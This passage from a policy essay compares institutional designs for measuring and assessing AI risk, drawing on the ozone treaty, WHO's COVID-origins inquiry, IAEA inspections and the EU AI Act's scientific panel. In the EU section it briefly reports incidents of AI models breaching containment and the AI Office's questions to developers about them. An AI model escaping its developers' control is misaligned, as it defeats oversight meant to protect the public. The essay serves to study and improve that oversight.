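Governments also asked the treaty's panels how to close the gaps in monitoring. By July 2021 the EU was leading a pilot project to find sites for an additional station, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 15 July 2021* (2021). Montzka and Rigby both helped write the special report. This probably made it easier for the assessors to know what to ask for, but it also meant they were partly assessing their own work.

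Good measurements do not always get a problem fixed. Factories that make a common refrigerant also create HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. According to EFCTC's *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025), atmospheric measurements in 2023 implied emissions 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes higher than the reported figures. The gap was about the same as in 2022, although the treaty's scientific panel had by then reported on the problem twice.

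### The missing records from Wuhan

The World Health Organization's expert group on the origins of COVID-19 had no independent source for the data it needed most. After almost three and a half years of work, its 27 members published WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) on 27 June 2025. They still lacked much of the information they needed to evaluate every hypothesis, according to WHO (2025).

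WHO had repeatedly asked China for three things, which its director-general listed, as CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* reported:

- hundreds of genetic sequences of the virus from early patients
- more detail about the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets
- information about the work and safety conditions at Wuhan's laboratories

China had not provided them. According to Health Policy Watch, the group had also asked China, Germany and the United States about an unpublished intelligence report covered in the press, but had not received the information by the time it finished.

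In *COVID's origins*, 23 of the original members wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supported an animal origin. They added that, without more data, nobody could be certain when, where or how the virus reached people. The group could not investigate a laboratory accident or rule one out.

Even a partial release of data had been useful. In 2023 Chinese researchers posted genetic data from the market in Wuhan to a shared database. The data gave further evidence that animals susceptible to the virus had been there, according to WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC*. This strengthened one explanation of the virus's origin but did not settle the question.

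Three days after the 2025 report, China's National Health Commission rejected part of it and complained of "manipulation and influence from certain countries and individuals", according to CGTN's *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025). The group's members also disagreed with each other; one had resigned and three had asked WHO to take their names off the report, according to Global News.

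Merging the assessors with a data body would not have solved this problem, because China could have refused a single institution just as easily. Separation can delay a request by months or years, but a refusal by the only holder of the data can stop it altogether. Some of the evidence may also be permanently lost, since nobody can now take blood samples from animals that traders sold in December 2019.

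### How old an AI test result gets

Satellite images and downloadable models give outsiders some evidence about AI, much as the stations in Japan and South Korea did about CFC-11. But a company's internal test results, incident logs and early model versions are more like the patient records in Wuhan, because they may exist only in the company's files.

Even data that a company shares promptly can be old by the time they appear in an annual report. Montzka and colleagues waited six months after submitting their paper for it to be published. Suppose researchers take two months to write up an AI test, the journal takes six to publish it, and the panel takes two more to add the result to its report. The result would be 10 months old when the report comes out and 22 months old when the next edition replaces it.

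If the length of software tasks AI can complete keeps doubling at the rate METR estimates, the best models will have moved on a long way in the meantime:

| Age of the result | Growth in task length, doubling every 7 months | Growth in task length, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months, if a data body publishes it directly | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 months, when the annual report appears | 2.7 times | 5.7 times |
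| 22 months, just before the next report | 8.8 times | 45 times |

A report that describes models completing one-hour tasks could be published when the newest models can do tasks of three to six hours. The report could still be the current edition when the newest models can do tasks of 9 to 45 hours.

The table exaggerates the problem in some ways. METR's estimate covers only software tasks, and other risk factors, such as how well hospitals defend themselves, change more slowly. Most AI researchers post their papers online before a journal reviews them, and the UN panel can issue short briefs between annual reports. AISI published its December 2026 network test within a month of the runs, but the panel's next annual report is not due until the following spring.

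A data body could remove most of the delay by publishing each checked result within weeks. The panel would then need a rule allowing it to cite those releases without waiting for someone to write a paper about them.

### What a right of request would have to cover

An AI panel could have a formal right to request measurements from the data body. It would make each request in writing and explain which of its conclusions the measurements might change. The data body would have to reply within a set time, perhaps 30 days, and explain any refusal. GCOS's three criteria would suit decisions about which requests to accept. The panel is the better judge of relevance, while the data body knows more about feasibility and cost.

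Whether a measurement is worth its cost depends on how it might change what governments do. The government in the earlier hospital example should spend $1 billion to avoid a $10 billion loss only if the probability of that loss is above 10%. It puts the probability at 8% and does nothing, so its expected loss is $800 million.

Suppose a new test has one chance in four of raising the estimate to 26% and three chances in four of lowering it to 2%. The government would spend the $1 billion after the bad result and accept an expected loss of $200 million after the good one. Its average cost would fall from $800 million to $400 million, so the test is worth up to $400 million. A test that could only move the estimate to 6% or 9% would be worth nothing for this decision, because the government would do nothing in either case.

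Confidential company results are the hardest to get. The data body's staff could read them under a confidentiality agreement and publish a summary for the panel to cite. Publishing only industry totals would not always protect the companies. If just two developers run a certain kind of test, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. The data body might then have to wait for more companies to report, or let a few panel members see the results in a secure room. If it uses the secure room, the panel should say which findings rest on evidence outsiders cannot check.

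After an incident, a panel may not realise for months that it needs the exact instructions a system received, its safeguard settings or the log of its actions, and by then the company may have deleted them. The right of request should therefore come with a power to order a company to preserve its records immediately, before anyone decides who may see them. A company would find this easier to accept than immediate disclosure, and it would prevent the kind of permanent loss that has hampered the search for the origins of COVID-19.

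Repeat tests require the same model as well as the same task. Developers replace their models often, so they would have to keep old versions working for an agreed period, perhaps two years. The panel should be able to ask for more runs, a different laboratory or different safeguards. More runs on an existing test network may cost only a few thousand dollars, whereas a new network can take months to build. The data body would need a budget for new tests, or it would tend to approve only requests that reused old ones.

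None of this would work against a company or government that refused to share its data. The data body could publish every unanswered request with the name of whoever held the data, but WHO named China and still did not get the records. A law requiring disclosure would be stronger, where a legislature was willing to pass one. The panel could also reduce the benefit of withholding data by publishing two estimates, one for each plausible answer. If a developer withheld its tests on biological weapons, governments would still know how serious the risk could be and could plan for the worse case.

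## Ways to divide the work for AI

An organisation that both collects data and assesses risk doesn't need a right to request more data, because its assessors can send their own inspectors to look again. Separate institutions lose this convenience but may be better protected from political pressure. How well they are protected depends on who funds them, who appoints the assessors, what the public sees and who can object.

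| Arrangement | Nearest example | Who pays | Who appoints the judges | What the public sees | Who may object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body measures and judges | International Atomic Energy Agency | Member states, on a fixed scale | A board of governments picks the head, who hires staff | Summaries, since most inspection data are confidential | Board members, by voting; the inspected state, by refusing entry |
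| Data body with one panel | WMO and the IPCC | Governments, through separate budgets | Governments elect the panel's leaders | The data and the panel's reports | Any government, over any sentence of a summary |
| Data body, with judgement left to states | Test-ban organisation (CTBTO) | Member states, on a fixed scale | Each government picks its own experts | Little, though member states get all the data | Any government can publish a different reading, but none can block one |
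| Data body with open data and several assessors | The carbon dioxide record | Governments pay for most data, assessors find their own money | Each assessor | All the data and every assessment | Anyone can criticise, but nobody can block |
| Separate centres under one treaty | EMEP, Europe's air pollution programme | Member states, on a fixed scale | Governments choose the host institutes, which hire staff | Measurements, emissions and model results | Governments, at yearly meetings |

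Letting each state make its own judgement gives governments the least to fight over at the data body, apart from its screening rules. But this only helps governments that have their own experts, so for AI it would mainly serve the United States, China, Britain and a few others.

### Nuclear inspectors who also draw conclusions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Governments declare their material, and inspectors verify the declarations with measurements, cameras, seals and swabs. The agency's staff then draw a conclusion about each country. If they report a breach, the 35 governments on the agency's board decide whether the country is in "non-compliance" and can refer it to the UN Security Council.

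A single body that both collects and assesses data is good at following up its own suspicions. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once. The IAEA's analysis of samples suggested it had done so several times, and the agency asked to visit two sites that might hold the waste. A separate panel would have had to spot the discrepancy in the agency's confidential data and then persuade the agency to investigate.

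North Korea refused the visit and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board did not declare it non-compliant until April, after the request for access had already caused the break. A body that only collected data would have needed the same access.

Iran is a harder case. On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's years of poor cooperation over nuclear material at undeclared sites amounted to non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

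The agency has not been back to the bombed sites since. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the agency's only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Nobody outside Iran can account for a stock of highly enriched uranium that the IAEA had previously verified. The agency estimated that the stock included about 440 kg enriched to 60% when the bombing started, enough for roughly ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

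Iran blames the attacks for the lost monitoring, and its envoy said that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. The United States, Britain, France and Germany blame Iran and cite the IAEA's view that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out.

The timing favours the view that the strikes disrupted inspections more than the finding did. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day of the vote, and the agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The bombing prevented the visit, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. So the finding did not immediately end inspections, although one day is too short to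 tell what Iran would have done next. Iran has also kept admitting inspectors to Bushehr, which it probably would not have done if it had rejected the agency as a biased judge. But Bushehr is a power station running on Russian fuel, and inspections there reveal little that Iran wants to hide.

Further attacks have made it harder for inspectors to return. Strikes hit nuclear sites again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In September Iran said normal inspections were "materially impracticable" under attack, according to Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026).

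The agency had already lost some access by judging Iran, before any bombing could explain the loss. In June 2022 the board criticised Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, and Iran responded by removing 27 of the agency's cameras. Iranian officials also say the June 2025 finding gave Israel a pretext to attack. The finding may have helped Israel justify the attack, but Israel's prime minister has said he ordered preparations in November 2024.

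Separation might therefore have saved the cameras, but probably not the inspections that ended in June 2025. If a data body had published only the size of the uranium stock, Israel and the United States would still have had much the same reason to attack, and Iran would have had the same reason to keep inspectors away from whatever survived.

Some proposals for AI would give a single institution even more to do. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of large models and could pause their development. The institutes could act quickly on any danger they found, but developers would have a strong reason to hide bad results, since a failed test could stop their work. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests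 only on models from its own country. The other institutes would then have to accept its results.

### How many assessors?

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) separates assessment from compliance monitoring. One body, similar to the IPCC, would build expert agreement about the risks and benefits of AI. A second organisation would set safety standards and might check whether countries followed them, possibly by inspecting large data centres. This second organisation would be more exposed than WMO because it would also write the rules.

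Ho and colleagues wanted a "clear buffer" between the experts and policymakers. They also recognized that an AI panel would lack the established science that makes it harder for governments to pressure the IPCC's experts. There is therefore more reason to have a second panel for AI, in case the first gives in to that pressure.

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much extra assessors would help, assuming that each institution fails independently of the others. Suppose a danger is real and someone powerful wants to keep it quiet. If there is only one assessor and pressure silences it with probability p, a warning gets out with probability 1 − p.

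With separate institutions, the data body has to publish and at least one assessor has to speak up. Pressure silences the data body with probability q and each assessor with probability p. All n assessors stay silent with probability pⁿ, so a warning gets out with probability

(1 − q)(1 − pⁿ)

The table uses p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, on the assumption that a data body is easier to protect.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance that a warning gets out |
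|---|---|---|
| Single body | 1 − 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Data body and one assessor | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Data body and two assessors | 0.9 × 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Data body and three assessors | 0.9 × 0.973 | 0.88 |

Separation with one panel does worse than the single body, because the panel is as easy to silence as before and the data body can now fail as well. Separation would match the single body only if it cut the panel's risk of being silenced from 30% to about 22%. This could happen if public data made it embarrassing to suppress the panel's conclusions, but not if any one government can block the panel's budget.

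A second assessor helps much more than a third, and no number of assessors can raise the chance of a warning above 0.90, because they all depend on the same data. After the second assessor, a second data body would be a better use of the money. With two data bodies and two assessors, the chance of a warning is also about 0.90, provided that either set of data is enough to reveal the danger.

Two complete single bodies would do slightly better still, at 0.91. This would be a sensible use of money for air samples or satellite images. Inside AI companies, however, two teams of inspectors would ask for the same logs and early models, and a company that reluctantly admits one team may refuse the other.

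The model leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Shared funders.** Suppose one donor pays all three assessors and can silence them together, with probability 0.2. Other pressures bring each assessor's total risk to the same 0.3 as before. The chance of a warning then falls from 0.88 to 0.72, hardly better than the single body.
- **False alarms.** If each assessor wrongly raises an alarm in 5% of quiet years, three independent assessors will raise at least one in about 14% of them. Governments could wait until two of the three agree. That would reduce false alarms to less than 1%, but the chance of hearing a real warning would drop to 0.71.
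- **Confidential data.** If only one of the three assessors may read a company's test results, the other two add nothing when the danger shows up only there, and the chance goes back to 0.63.

It also assumes that governments would listen to every warning. A government faced with three assessments may just quote the one it likes best, which it could not do with a single agreed text.

Disagreement between assessors can still be useful. Workshop participants quoted by Jackson and colleagues expected that assessing AI risk would require several models instead of one. If models with different assumptions give similar answers, confidence in those answers should rise, while different answers indicate which assumption matters most. Two models may disagree about the size of the damage but rank the possible safeguards in the same order, and a government choosing between safeguards may need only the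 ranking.

### Europe's air pollution centres

EMEP grew out of the dispute over acid rain. In the 1970s, lakes in Scandinavia were losing their fish, largely because of sulphur blown in from other countries. Governments on both sides of the Cold War signed a convention on cross-border air pollution in 1979, and EMEP provides the science for it.

The work is divided among institutes in several countries. National stations measure the pollution, and NILU, a Norwegian research institute, coordinates the measurements and keeps the database. Modelling centres calculate where the pollution goes. One is at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute in Oslo and another was set up in Moscow, so each Cold War bloc had its own. A centre in Vienna collects and checks the emissions figures that governments report, and a research institute nearby works out cheap ways to reduce the damage.

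Dividing the work provides a useful check, because the modellers cannot quietly adjust the measurements to hide a discrepancy. The modellers start from reported emissions and the weather, while NILU's figures come from instruments. If the stations record much more sulphur than the model predicts, a country may have under-reported its emissions, the model may be wrong, or the stations may be in the wrong places.

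EMEP also attributes pollution to its sources, publishing tables of how much of each country's pollution comes from each of the others. These are known in the field as "blame matrices". In Syria's case, Russia shut down the investigating body because it assigned blame, whereas European governments used EMEP's results to negotiate cuts in sulphur emissions. They probably tolerated the tables because most countries both sent and received pollution, and because the same published method covered every country, so no investigator had to single out one government.

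A 1984 protocol requires members in Europe to contribute to EMEP's international costs on a fixed scale, so a minister who dislikes one result cannot easily stop paying the centre that produced it. But governments also agree the work plan and budget for all the centres, so they could weaken both measurement and modelling at the same meeting. EMEP therefore still has the shared-funder problem, although funding required by treaty is much safer than funding from a donor who can leave.

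An AI treaty could likewise pay for one centre to count chips, another to run tests, a third to collect incident reports and a fourth to assess the risks. Placing one in China and another in the United States might make each government more willing to trust the results. However, blame would be harder to assign than it is for air pollution in Europe, because there is no equivalent of wind and emissions data for calculating a company's share of the responsibility for a cyberattack.

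### The EU's scientific panel

In the EU, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, both gathers information from the developers of general-purpose models and enforces the rules that apply to them. A scientific panel of 60 experts advises the office.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or if a model seems to meet the conditions for the stricter rules on "systemic risk". The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and request safety measures. It does not have to do so, because under the law, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "may" use these powers.

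The panel can issue an alert by a simple majority, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. It can ask the Commission to obtain information from a company if only a third of its members agree, or 20, including an expert in charge of the task. But the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets the AI Office refuse the request, for example because the data might leak, so the panel has less freedom to collect evidence than to issue alerts.

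The same regulation leaves the panel dependent on the Commission in other ways. The Commission appoints the experts for two-year terms, chooses the chair after hearing the panel's recommendation, and provides the secretariat. It can dismiss experts only on certain grounds, which is the kind of protection a chief statistician needs, but it could also decline to renew them. Experts are paid only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they can prepare an alert on their own initiative but would not be paid for it.

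The rules are stricter about industry. Experts on the EU panel cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the secretariat publishes their declarations of interests. The UN's AI panel has no duty to publish its members' declarations. The EU panel's opinions are also public, except where they would reveal business secrets or harm the "strategic interests of the Union", a potentially broad exception.

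The Commission had planned to rely on the panel's alerts between August 2025 and August 2026, before the Commission's full powers took effect (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*). But it did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so nobody could send alerts for ten of those twelve months. When the full powers took effect on 2 August, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

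The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. It has since contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to say how often their models had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU and what they had changed. The Commission's account, dated 25 November, mentions no qualified alert. The panel spent much of its second regular meeting planning its first work on cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

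The panel can't be faulted much yet for not issuing an alert, because the Commission already knew about the incidents and was asking questions. Alerts will matter more when the panel sees a danger that the Commission would prefer not to act on. The panel has already questioned two of the largest developers, which is an informal version of the right of request.

Until the EU can verify what AI companies report, an independent panel will still be assessing data that come largely from the companies whose risks it is meant to judge. An open letter to EU leaders, described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, complains that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

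### Two reports for different readers

Before the UN created its panel, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposed two assessments. Governments would help write a broad UN report on the benefits and risks of AI over several years, much as they do at the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a yearly report on the risks of the most advanced systems, with full control of the text and a permanent home outside the UN.

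They argued that no single process could be both quick and widely accepted. Under the proposal, the UN could formally request the yearly report and use it as evidence. The UN and the scientists would otherwise work separately, so that a delay at the UN could not hold up the scientists.

Pouget and colleagues admitted that none of the possible hosts for the scientists was ideal. The network of AI safety institutes looked fairly safe from political disputes but included few countries. The OECD had the most relevant experience, but many governments saw it as a club of rich countries. The International Science Council, a non-governmental organisation, was more independent and inclusive but often relied on project funding.

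Having two reports also creates problems. A government that dislikes the scientists' findings can say, perhaps for years, that it is waiting for the UN report. If the UN report relies too heavily on the yearly one, countries that had no say in the yearly report may reject both. Neither report would involve collecting data. The proposal mentions trusted intermediaries that could filter and anonymise companies' figures, but leaves the details to others.

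The UN then set up a panel of scientists whose text governments cannot edit, which is close to what the proposal had advised against. The most similar model in the proposal is the UN's committee on atomic radiation, where governments supply data and review drafts but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee has only 31 member countries.

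As a result, there are now two scientist-led reports with the same chair, and they are far from independent in the sense the calculation requires. The UN was supposed to contribute a report approved by governments, but there is still no such report. Still, according to the proposal, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the best choice if only one process were possible.

### A repository that companies might trust

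The risk-modelling workshop came closer to the two-institution proposal. Its participants wanted a third party independent of both government and industry to hold confidential information about AI incidents and threats. They also saw the appeal of an assessment body alongside it that would compare several independently built risk models, as the IPCC does with climate models.

Jackson and colleagues cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model for the repository. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their approach instructions. A crew from another airline had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The US aviation regulator opened a reporting scheme in 1975, but many pilots did not want to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA took over the scheme in 1976.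 It removes names from the reports, and the regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot files a report within ten days.

The example does not quite match what participants asked for, because NASA is a government agency and the aviation regulator pays for the system. Pilots trust it because NASA cannot punish them and has kept their names secret. An AI repository might therefore work inside a government, as long as it had no part in enforcement and the law protected its files. Participants also wanted legal protection for people who disclose a danger in good faith before anyone has a fix.

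Removing names from reports works less well for AI than for aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a detailed description of an incident may be enough to identify one of them. Voluntary reports are also a poor measure of how often incidents happen, because a rise in reports could mean either that there were more accidents or that people were more honest about them. Reports to the repository could reveal new kinds of danger, but they would be weak evidence of trends unless the law also required companies to report serious incidents.

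Workshop participants suggested several ways to handle secrecy, such as having a repository publish general findings and give sensitive details only to organisations with the right clearance or legal mandate. They thought that the structure of a risk model, meaning how one step leads to another, was often more useful to share than its exact numbers. Sharing the structure would let outsiders check part of the reasoning, but not whether the repository's numbers were right.

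They were more doubtful about the assessment body. They noted that the IPCC faced political pressure and that its reports had tended to understate the pace of climate change. AI developers and their governments would also have reasons to play down the risks. A small body of specialists could resist them more easily, but it might struggle to win trust or get the information it needed. The workshop did not settle on one design, and suggested fitting the arrangement to the decision it would inform.

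It also suggests that assessors update their work when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable model or a new type of attack, as well as on fixed dates. This would suit almost any of the arrangements, and the repository's incoming reports could trigger the updates. Governments that wanted to delay an awkward assessment would then have to argue about whether the event had happened, which is harder than arguing about a timetable.
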